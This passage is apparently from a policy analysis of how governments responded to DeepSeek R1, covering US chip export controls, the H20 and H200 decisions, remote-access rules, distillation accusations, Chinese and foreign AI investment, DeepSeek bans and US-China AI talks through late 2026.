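| Blackwell chips, such as the GB300 | the generation after the H100 and H200 | never legal |

The H20 is a poor chip for training models but a good one for running them. For every token a model generates, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can answer. Reasoning models write very long answers, so the H20 became more valuable after R1.

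Two changes to US export controls were under way before R1 caused alarm. In January 2025, at the end of Biden's term, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers under a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. On 20 January Trump ordered a review of the whole export control system. Tighter controls might have come without R1.

### What R1 showed about the controls

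Yasir Atalan, a data fellow at the think tank CSIS, wrote in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that R1 had appeared "contrary to what export controls promised". He argued that companies which cannot buy chips will find ways to need fewer, and he wanted narrower restrictions with better enforcement. But he thought chips still mattered, because DeepSeek depended on American hardware and he expected a chip shortage to stop Chinese companies from serving customers around the world.

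A few days after the sell-off, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made the controls even more important. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so he had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but his premises can be checked independently.

One premise was that DeepSeek had obtained most of its chips without breaking the rules. Amodei thought its H800s had probably shipped before the October 2023 ban. Citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, he put DeepSeek's stock at about 50,000 H100s, H800s and H20s, which together cost around $1 billion. Only the H100s would have had to be smuggled. He guessed that the major American companies had two or three times as many chips, so DeepSeek was not especially short of them.

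DeepSeek probably trained V3 and R1 on chips that the original 2022 export limits allowed. No purchase records are public, but DeepSeek's papers name the H800 as the training chip for both models, and a company that could smuggle freely would have preferred H100s. The 2022 limits therefore failed, because a Chinese company trained a near-frontier model on a chip they allowed. R1 is weak evidence about the stricter 2023 limits, because chips last for years and DeepSeek was probably still using ones bought before those limits took effect.

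Amodei also denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's efficiency. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year for everyone. V3 came roughly a year after comparable American models and was, in his generous estimate, about a factor of two worse, so the trend implied that it would cost about an eighth as much. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $30 million, V3's $5.6 million was a little under a fifth of Sonnet's cost, which is no better than the trend.

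The trend accounts for the size of DeepSeek's savings, so the controls probably influenced where it looked for savings more than how much it saved. Its engineers wrote special code to work around the H800's slow links, which they would have had less reason to do with H100s.

DeepSeek's own statements contradict the view that it has plenty of chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the "embargo on high-end chips" was a major obstacle. In April 2026 the company said it could not offer V4 Pro to most customers because it lacked chips, as Chris McGuire noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' assessment of that model. The 2026 statement is more convincing, because Liang may have wanted to make DeepSeek's achievements look more impressive, while a company loses money by telling customers they cannot have a product. The 2026 statement also fits Atalan's expectation that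 controls would limit how widely Chinese companies could offer their models.

Amodei's most important premise was that advanced AI would soon take far more money and chips to build. In early 2025 companies were spending so little on training models to reason that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought large gains, and several companies could afford that. He expected spending to rise quickly to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027, AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips. Smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $100 billion, and a million chips would cost $20 billion at the $20,000 a chip that DeepSeek apparently paid. If China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a time, and they might use it to build a lasting lead.

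Later models give Amodei's forecast mixed support. The Chinese lag grew after R1, as he expected, and V4 was about eight months behind. But Kimi K3 was only four to five months behind in July 2026, and American officials said that the developers of both V4 and K3 had used banned Blackwell chips. If the officials are right, enough chips leak through the controls for Chinese companies to stay close; otherwise, these companies can do so with fewer of the best chips than Amodei thought.

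McGuire drew a more favourable conclusion about the controls from V4. He credited them with helping to create a seven-month American lead and argued that closing the loopholes would extend it to years. But nobody knows how large the lead would have been without controls. It also averaged roughly seven months from 2023 to 2025, so it did not grow steadily as the rules got stricter.

### Bans on DeepSeek

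The leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the most direct official use of R1 as an argument for tighter export controls. On 30 January 2025, John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, wrote to the national security adviser, Mike Waltz (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips Critical to China's*, 2025). They asked him to consider restricting Nvidia's H20 chip, keeping Chinese models out of critical infrastructure and barring federal agencies from buying them, except for intelligence and research. They also asked for stricter licensing for countries such as Singapore, which accounted for 22% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue although most of those chips went to users elsewhere.

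The letter is inconsistent about which chip DeepSeek used, the fact most relevant to its first request. One paragraph says DeepSeek made "extensive use" of the H20 for its new model, and the next says it made extensive use of the H800. DeepSeek's papers support the H800. Selling that chip to China was already illegal, so R1's training was a weaker argument for restricting the H20 than the letter implied. The better argument was that the H20 would help Chinese companies run models like R1.

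The US Navy told its personnel in January 2025 not to use DeepSeek, and on 31 January Texas became the first state to ban it from government devices. New York and Virginia did the same in February. That month, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a bill that would ban it from federal devices. In the defence authorisation act of December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

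These measures targeted DeepSeek mainly for security reasons. The company stores users' data on servers in China, according to its privacy policy. The bans took some potential customers away from DeepSeek but did not slow its research or speed up American developers.

### The H20 restriction and its reversal

In April 2025 the administration began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chips to China, which stopped the sales. Nvidia told investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion. Nvidia said the government was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a standard justification for chip controls since 2022, and it did not cite DeepSeek as a reason.

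R1 may still have influenced the decision. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had cited it in January when they asked for this restriction, and their committee published a critical report on DeepSeek the same week Nvidia disclosed the new requirement. Of the administration's early steps, this one best fits the prediction that a leader hinders a rival that has come close.

The ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China lasted three months. In July the administration "quietly reversed its policy" and told Nvidia that it could resume shipments, Becher wrote in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to remain dependent on American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade agreement under which China would supply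 rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales to China.

The dependence argument concerns the chip industry more than AI models. Developers write software to suit the chips they use. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei and adapt their software to its chips. Huawei will then have more money for research and a better product to sell abroad. The United States could slow Huawei down by selling H20s, but this would also give DeepSeek and other Chinese developers more computing power.

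Moolenaar thought this was a bad bargain. In an 18 July letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he wrote that the H20 was far better than anything Chinese chipmakers could produce, especially in its memory. He said the committee's April report had shown that H20s directly enabled DeepSeek's development. That claim is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's account of training on H800s. Moolenaar also reminded Lutnick of his own statement at his confirmation hearing that China must stop "using our tools to compete with us".

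Both arguments depend on how good Huawei's chips are. If they are poor, Nvidia's chips give Chinese AI companies much that they could not get at home, as Moolenaar said. If they are nearly as good as Nvidia's, access to Nvidia's chips adds less, and taking Huawei's customers is worth more. Another weakness of the dependence argument is that Beijing can tell Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips.

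### The AI Action Plan

Trump ordered a national plan for AI on 23 January 2025, after R1's release but before the sell-off. The administration published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July. Most of it aimed to speed up American AI by cutting regulation, granting faster permits for data centres and power supplies, and selling packages of American chips and models to allies. It also promised better enforcement of chip controls. DeepSeek seems most likely to have influenced the plan's support for American open-weight models, since R1 had made Chinese ones popular around the world.

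The plan also gave CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, the job of evaluating Chinese models. According to NIST, the job included assessing how widely people used foreign AI and whether it had security weaknesses. CAISI began with DeepSeek and found, among other problems, that agents built on its models were much easier to hijack than those built on American ones. It also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Such reports might deter some customers, but they do not hinder a developer's research.

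The administration had already dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, after complaints from industry and allied governments. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later said the rule would have stifled AI around the world. Dropping the rule made it easier for American companies to sell chips abroad, but also removed a safeguard against Chinese companies using those chips in other countries, a problem the administration returned to in 2026.

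### The H200 decision

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 can do nearly seven times as much arithmetic per second as the H20, so this was a far larger concession than July's. The government would collect 25% of the proceeds, and Trump said the sales would help keep American companies ahead, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers want US to disclose any approvals of Nvidia H200 China licences*.

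Officials' reported reasoning concerned Huawei rather than DeepSeek. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quotes a press report that the White House had compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 chips, with Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72, and found that they performed equally well. If the finding is right, each Huawei chip performs about a fifth as well as Nvidia's best. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but only if it can manufacture enough, so officials also considered its production capacity.

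Members of both parties objected to Trump's approval of H200 chip sales to China. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill that would require the government to notify Congress before any chip at least as capable as the H20 is sold to China, as it does for arms sales (Bloomberg, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval*, 2025). Gregory Meeks, the committee's leading Democrat, and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded information on the decision, citing the chips' military uses (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025).

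The bureau published its rule in January 2026. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), the bureau would judge applications one by one, refuse any with a military end user and limit remote access to the chips. Meeks called the policy a strategic mistake. He pointed out that the Justice Department had just broken up a network that had smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China.

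Mast later published the licensing figures. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and the bureau approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, as Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported. The Pentagon lists all four as having links to the Chinese military. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

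In six months, the bureau licensed almost a million chips, more than 17 times as many as DeepSeek was thought to own when it built R1. That was close to the number Amodei had doubted anyone could smuggle into China.

Far fewer arrived. The table draws on Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), reporting by Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters, and Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

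| Date in 2026 | State of H200 sales to China |
|---|---|
| 24 February | none sold |
| May | about 10 companies cleared to buy, none supplied |
| 14 July | "very few" shipped, according to Kessler |
| quarter ending 25 October | $2.4 billion sold, including any related chips |
| early November | about 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong |
| 17 November | Nvidia no longer shipping, with no plans to resume |

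$2.4 billion would buy roughly 100,000 H200s at $20,000 to $30,000 each. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong were waiting because the Chinese government had withheld permission to import them in bulk. Nvidia did not say why it had stopped shipping. By late 2026 the Chinese government was doing more than the US government to keep H200s out of China.

The approvals are still the hardest fact to reconcile with the prediction that a leader hinders a close rival, because they show what the American government was willing to do. The prediction could be defended by arguing that officials were trying to hinder a different rival. If selling H200s takes customers from Huawei, it hinders China's chip industry while helping China's AI developers. But even if some of the Chinese requests for 3.4 million chips were inflated, companies would hardly have asked for so many if Huawei could already supply what they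 needed.

Trade talks and lobbying explain the timing better. The H20 reversal came with a deal on magnets, and the H200 decision came after a summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Meeks accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" in broader negotiations. Besides winning in AI, the administration wanted magnets, revenue and calmer relations with Beijing, and it was prepared to give up some of its AI advantage to get them. Contest models usually assume that a country wants only to win the race.

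### Action against distillation

On 23 April 2026, the day before DeepSeek released V4, the White House science office formally accused Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. It said it would explore ways to hold them accountable. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

Stopping distillation would hinder China directly, but the April measures carried no penalties. Jessica Brandt noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' assessment that companies caught distilling faced few real consequences. She suggested imposing financial sanctions on these companies or adding them to the Entity List. American firms need a licence to supply a company on that list, and the government usually refuses.

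The administration chose not to list DeepSeek. In June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off listing it and more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. At a hearing on 14 July, Meeks said that the department had added no Chinese company to the list since October, the longest gap in over a decade. Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important too.

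The same hearing exposed a gap in the ban on Blackwell chips. Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China may have been able to buy them. The bureau had issued guidance on the problem on 31 May, but Bill Huizenga, a Republican, complained that it let companies keep Blackwells they had already obtained through loopholes or smuggling. Kessler said that companies without a licence should report themselves, which Huizenga called "unacceptable".

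### After Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 two days after that hearing. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Only the measurements most favourable to K3 show a lead nearly that small. As in January 2025, people in Washington perceived a smaller gap than most measurements suggested.

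Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of cheating on 22 July. He said it had acquired servers containing GB300s and used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as quoted in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model and switched between access methods to avoid detection. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026) of The Next Web.

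Kratsios made a specific claim about Thailand, but he said only that Moonshot had probably used the chips for training. The alleged copying of Fable can explain only part of K3's ability. Fable had been on general sale for at most five weeks when K3 came out, so copying it could have affected only the last stage of training.

Officials and companies also argued over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models inside the United States. In *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*, Feng (2026) linked the debate to the models' growing use abroad and to Washington's worries about China's progress. Under a ban, Moonshot would lose American customers, but American companies would lose access to cheap models, and many of them opposed a ban. Chow listed two other undecided questions: how tightly to control access to the best American models, and how to get more of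 the world to use American AI.

The administration's next major step was a rule on *remote access*, which means using chips in another country over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security released it on 15 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import a Blackwell chip might be able to rent one in Thailand or Malaysia. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

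"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts for about 15,800 units, and the limit is about 760 H200s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which are about as fast by this measure, would have totaled 32 million units. So a Chinese company could no longer count on renting enough chips abroad to repeat V3's training run at the same speed.

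The rule hinders Chinese developers and covers the kind of access that Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not name a Chinese model. It cites the growth of cloud computing as the reason for the rule and presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on shipments.

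Another possible cause was a scandal at Nvidia, where Huang had resigned a few days earlier amid allegations about his personal relationships, including one with an alleged Chinese spy. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have affected when the rule came out, but the idea came earlier. Kessler had told Congress in July to expect more regulation of AI chips, and *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, from Tom's Hardware, described plans for such a rule that officials might share with industry as early as September. K3 could have added to the pressure, though work on the overseas subsidiary problem had begun before its release.

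The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Mast published the chip approvals. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and the bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January.

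## How China and other countries responded

Most contest models predict that a follower will try harder once it learns it has drawn close to the leader. Chinese companies and the Chinese government put more into AI after R1, but much of the increase had begun before January 2025. Beijing has also restricted imports of the American chips that its AI developers want, which is hard to reconcile with trying to build the best model first.

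### Alibaba's investment plan

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, made the largest Chinese commitment. On 24 February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure, more than it had spent on such infrastructure in the previous decade (Alibaba, 2025). Its previous big pledge was 200 billion yuan ($28 billion) over three years (Huang, 2020).

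Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had explained the plan to analysts on 20 February, according to the transcript in Fintool's *Alibaba Group* (2025). He said the company's "first and foremost goal" was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI able to do 80% of what humans can. Wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so he thought AGI could affect or even replace that half. He also described an "explosion" of demand since Chinese New Year on 29 January. About 60% to 70% of the new demand was for running models rather than training them.

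The plan looks less like a reaction to R1 when compared with Alibaba's earlier spending. The company's capital expenditure was already 31.8 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2024. That was up 80% from the previous quarter, according to EqualOcean's *Alibaba Announces CNY 380 Bn Investment in Cloud and AI*, and up 260% from a year earlier, according to Li (2025) on the business site TMTPost. Four quarters at that rate come to about 127 billion yuan. The new plan, which Wu expected to spread about evenly over three years, also comes to about 127 billion a year, so Alibaba had promised to keep spending at roughly the pace it had reached before R1 came out.

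R1 may still have made the promise easier to give. An analyst suggested on the call that a good free model moves the profit from models to computing power. Wu replied that every model, open or closed, has to run on a cloud, and that cloud computing was Alibaba's clearest way to make money from AI. The surge in demand he described began within days of DeepSeek's app becoming famous, although he did not credit DeepSeek with it. In the lottery contest, this extra demand counts as a bigger prize rather than a closer rival. DeepSeek was a Chinese competitor to Alibaba as well as a problem for the United States. Wu said little about the United States except that Alibaba's cloud could use many kinds of chips, so new export rules would not disrupt the plan.

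### The rush to publish weights

Many more Chinese developers published their models' weights after R1, but only some of them were changing their policy. The clearest change was at Baidu, whose chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead. In February 2025 Baidu promised to publish the weights of Ernie 4.5, and it did so on 30 June. Moonshot kept Kimi k1.5 closed in January but released Kimi K2 openly in July. But Zhipu and Alibaba had been publishing weights since 2023, Tencent had released a large open model in November 2024, and MiniMax had published one a few days before R1.

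Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* explains that developers give models away to attract users, then sell services around them. Alibaba can do this through its cloud business, but it is harder for companies with little else to sell. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026) describes China's AI industry as weakly profitable because the strategy relies on revenue that may come later.

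R1 made open weights look to users abroad like the Chinese way of competing, and the attention DeepSeek received gave other Chinese developers good reason to publish their weights too. Publishing weights is a way to compete for adoption, but it also helps rivals catch up. A company that thought the first to reach some level of capability would take everything would probably not do it.

### Chinese and American spending

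Chinese companies spent far more in the following years. The rating agency Moody's put the capital expenditure of leading Chinese technology companies at about $65 billion in 2025 and forecast $140–165 billion a year for 2026 and 2027 (summarised in Caixin Global, 2026). Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* gives forecasts of $140 billion for 2026 and $165 billion for 2027, and reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, plans to spend up to $70 billion. Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice the rate in its February 2025 plan. Tencent's spending rose 176% over the year to 52.8 billion yuan, and Baidu's nearly tripled to 11.4 billion.

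The Chinese companies more than doubled their spending in a year, but American spending rose about as fast, so their relative position barely changed. In 2025 Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon alone spent about $380 billion, nearly six times the Chinese total. Moody's expected the six largest American companies to spend over $785 billion in 2026, between five and six times the Chinese total for that year.

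Moody's expects the gap in computing infrastructure to widen. According to the International Energy Agency, American data centres had 52 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and Chinese ones had 28; by 2030 it expects 100 and 67. The American lead would grow from 24 gigawatts to 33, but American capacity would fall from 1.9 times China's to 1.5 times. In the lottery contest the chance of winning depends on the ratio, so on these forecasts China's position improves somewhat. However, the figures cover all data centres, not only those used for AI, and Chinese data centres probably use weaker chips.

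The Chinese companies also have less money to draw on. The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* notes that Alibaba's net profit fell 75% in a quarter when its capital expenditure rose 75%, and that it then raised about $10.2 billion by selling shares. Even so, BOFIT found that Chinese investment in AI kept growing in the first seven months of 2026 while the country's total investment fell.

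This evidence fits the prediction that a follower's effort rises, but supports it only weakly. Alibaba's surge began before R1, and rising demand for AI would have produced similar figures in both countries. American limits on chip sales also keep Chinese spending below what the companies might otherwise choose.

### What Beijing did

Foreign commentators most often cite Xi Jinping's symposium on private business, held on 17 February 2025, as Beijing's response. Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025) noted that it was the first since 2018 and that technology entrepreneurs made up a larger share of participants than they had then. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, concluded that his presence showed the government had made AI a core part of national strategy.

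The guest list is weak evidence for that conclusion. The official account, Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), mentions neither AI nor DeepSeek. It reports Xi's promises of equal access to markets, affordable financing and protection for private firms' legal rights. Six executives spoke, from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the farming group New Hope, a chip designer, a robot maker and Xiaomi, and none of them ran a company known mainly for language models. Fortune (2025) attributed the friendlier attitude to private business to the slowing economy and said the shift began before R1. Liang had already attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on January 20th, the day R1 came out, so officials had noticed DeepSeek a week before American investors did.

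Most of the state's other measures also have a history, as the table shows.

| Policy | Before R1 | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| State funds | national chip funds from 2014, the third worth 344 billion yuan (May 2024); a 60 billion yuan AI fund (17 January 2025) | a venture capital fund meant to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years (March 2025) |
| Spreading AI through the economy | "AI Plus" in the premier's annual report (March 2024) | "AI Plus" plan with targets (August 2025) |
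| Domestic chips | long-standing policy, more urgent after the American controls of 2022 | pressure on companies not to buy Nvidia's H20 (2025); limits on H200 imports (2026) |
| Travel by AI staff | no comparable reports about DeepSeek | reported advice to avoid the United States (February 2025) |

Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told GZERO Media that DeepSeek had convinced policymakers "to push hard on tech advancement now". Thibaut cited as evidence the venture fund, more central bank lending for technology and easier stock market listings for unprofitable firms. These measures cover technology in general, and a fund of that size takes months to prepare, so R1 is very unlikely to have prompted them, though it may have increased support for them.

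Of China's measures, the travel advice seems the most likely to have been a direct reaction to R1. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that they might reveal secrets or be detained by the Americans. In March The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Neither China nor DeepSeek confirmed this. If the reports are right, Beijing had decided that DeepSeek's staff knew something worth protecting, even though the company was publishing its methods.

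Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 chip and then held back the H200, each time after Washington had allowed sales. This policy is harder to explain as part of a race for the best model. Brookings attributes the H200 limits to a wish to favour China's own chip industry. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said there was a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China developed its own chips, which he thought were many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

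Refusing American chips makes sense for China over the long term, because Chinese chipmakers need customers in order to improve and Washington could stop the sales again at any time. A government that wanted its developers to overtake OpenAI within a year or two would let them have the best chips they could get. R1 may have encouraged the refusal by making it seem that Chinese developers could manage with less. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, took that view of American restrictions when he said, "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough," according to GZERO Media.

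### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

The contest models assume that both sides have the same goal. An article from AEI (2025), an American think tank, recounts that an audience member at a conference that spring asked how Xi could tolerate even a slight American lead if he believed what American laboratories said about AGI. The article answers that Chinese policymakers care much more about putting AI to use in the near future. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) likewise calls the idea of a two-country race to AGI misleading. According to Brookings, Chinese companies compete instead on efficiency, adoption and building AI into phones, cars and robots, although Liang and Wu are exceptions.

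The official "AI Plus" plan supports the doubters. In it, the State Council sets targets for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan also covers research, but it sets no date for overtaking the United States or building AGI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) nevertheless introduced the plan as Beijing's latest strategy for "winning the AI race", which is fair only if winning means getting the most out of the technology.

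Jamestown Foundation (2025) disagrees with the doubters, arguing that Beijing is combining wide adoption of AI with a pursuit of general intelligence. It cites R1's launch and Wu's statement that AGI is a certainty, but these show that companies want AGI, which the doubters mostly concede. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, which sets out both sides, notes that the government had already set a goal in 2017 of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its sceptic replies that Beijing then had in mind things like facial recognition and self-driving cars.

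Xi came closest to a direct statement at a Politburo study session in April 2025, where he called for self-reliance in AI and told colleagues to recognise the gaps in China's basic research and core technology. He evidently did not think R1 had brought China level with the US. On balance, the public record suggests that the government wants strong models, its own chips and wide use of AI, but has not bet everything on reaching AGI first. If so, it values the prize in the contest models less than many American executives do, and its response to news that the gap has closed should be smaller. But officials might keep a crash programme secret, so the published plans cannot rule one out.

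### Investment elsewhere

Other governments could see R1 differently, as a competitive model built by a company outside the small group of leaders. Several announced plans within a month.

| | Announcement | Size | Already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | its own foundation model (30 January 2025) | part of a mission worth 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) | mission approved in March 2024 |
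| France | investment in data centres and AI (9 February) | €109 billion, mostly private | national AI strategy since 2018 |
| European Union | InvestAI (11 February) | €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" | seven smaller "AI factories" chosen in December 2024 |
| South Korea | chips for a national computing centre (17 February) | 10,000 advanced chips within the year | centre planned in 2024 |

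India was the most explicit in concluding from DeepSeek that a small budget could produce a powerful model. When Sam Altman visited in 2023, he called it "totally hopeless" for a small team with $10 million to compete with OpenAI in training foundation models. In late January 2025 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, answered critics of the Indian programme's small budget by pointing to DeepSeek's powerful model and its cost of about $5.5 million. That figure covered only the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, so it made the task look easier than it was. Two days after Vaishnaw's remarks, the government invited proposals for an Indian model, and in April it chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build one. The programme and its budget predate R1, and some people already supported backing a home-grown model, but the urgency and the argument that it could be done cheaply were new.

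The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI at a summit in Paris. She rejected the idea that Europe was too late and said that "global leadership is still up for grabs", which a country might conclude from R1. Private companies and investors pledged most of the money, €150 billion. But the plan centred on four gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each, while DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048. A government persuaded mainly by R1's low cost would have had less reason to build on that scale. President Emmanuel Macron compared France's €109 billion with the American Stargate project, announced three weeks earlier. South Korea's acting president, Choi Sang-mok, justified his country's chip purchases by saying that competition in AI was moving from companies to whole countries.

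These announcements show that governments still thought the AI race was worth entering, but not how much R1 changed their minds. The Paris summit had been scheduled for months, and Stargate gave governments another reason to announce large sums.

Countries can also use Chinese models instead of building their own. Tech Wire Asia (2025) suggested in March 2025 that cheap open models would help emerging economies develop AI businesses. China has since tried to use this to gain influence. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes a new Chinese-led organisation for AI governance with 29 founding members, including Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa and Pakistan. A narrow gap between the United States and China gives countries that use Chinese models a better choice of supplier and less need to compete.

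### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Several governments restricted DeepSeek in January and February 2025. Italy's data protection authority blocked it from processing Italians' data on 30 January, after the company told the authority that European law did not apply to it. Taiwan barred government departments from using DeepSeek, and Australia removed it from federal government devices on 4 February, citing an unacceptable security risk. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the app in mid-February. It found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to another Chinese company without users' consent, and let downloads resume at the end of April.

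Like the American bans, these measures did not slow DeepSeek's research or speed up anyone else's, so they were not racing responses. They applied to DeepSeek's app and the data it sent to China, and anyone in these countries could still download R1's weights and run the model on a local computer. India planned to host the model on Indian servers for that reason.

The same governments had also acted against technology companies for reasons unrelated to a capability gap. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over similar privacy concerns, Australia banned TikTok from government devices the same year, and Taiwan already kept Chinese technology out of government systems. R1 explains the timing of the DeepSeek restrictions, because regulators had little reason to examine an app that hardly anyone used, but it does not explain the policy behind them.

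### Talks between the United States and China

A narrower gap could make cooperation more or less likely. When the two sides are close, each has more to lose by slowing down but also more reason to want the other to be careful. In Silipo's laboratory races, starting level made participants more likely to cooperate.

The American and Chinese governments had begun to talk about AI before R1. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. No official dialogue on AI followed during President Trump's first year back in office, so any effect R1 had on Washington's willingness to talk was slow to appear.

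Talks resumed in 2026. At a May summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the governments agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that another dialogue would take place by November. The "super intelligence" in the title is the Trump administration's term for AI.

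Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report of his speech, adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. According to Bessent, the leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons but does not limit how fast either country can develop models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

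Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the renewed talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times (2026)). This explanation does not fit the dates well. The leaders agreed to the dialogue in May 2026, sixteen months after R1 was released and two months before Kimi K3. At that time, CAISI had just estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind.

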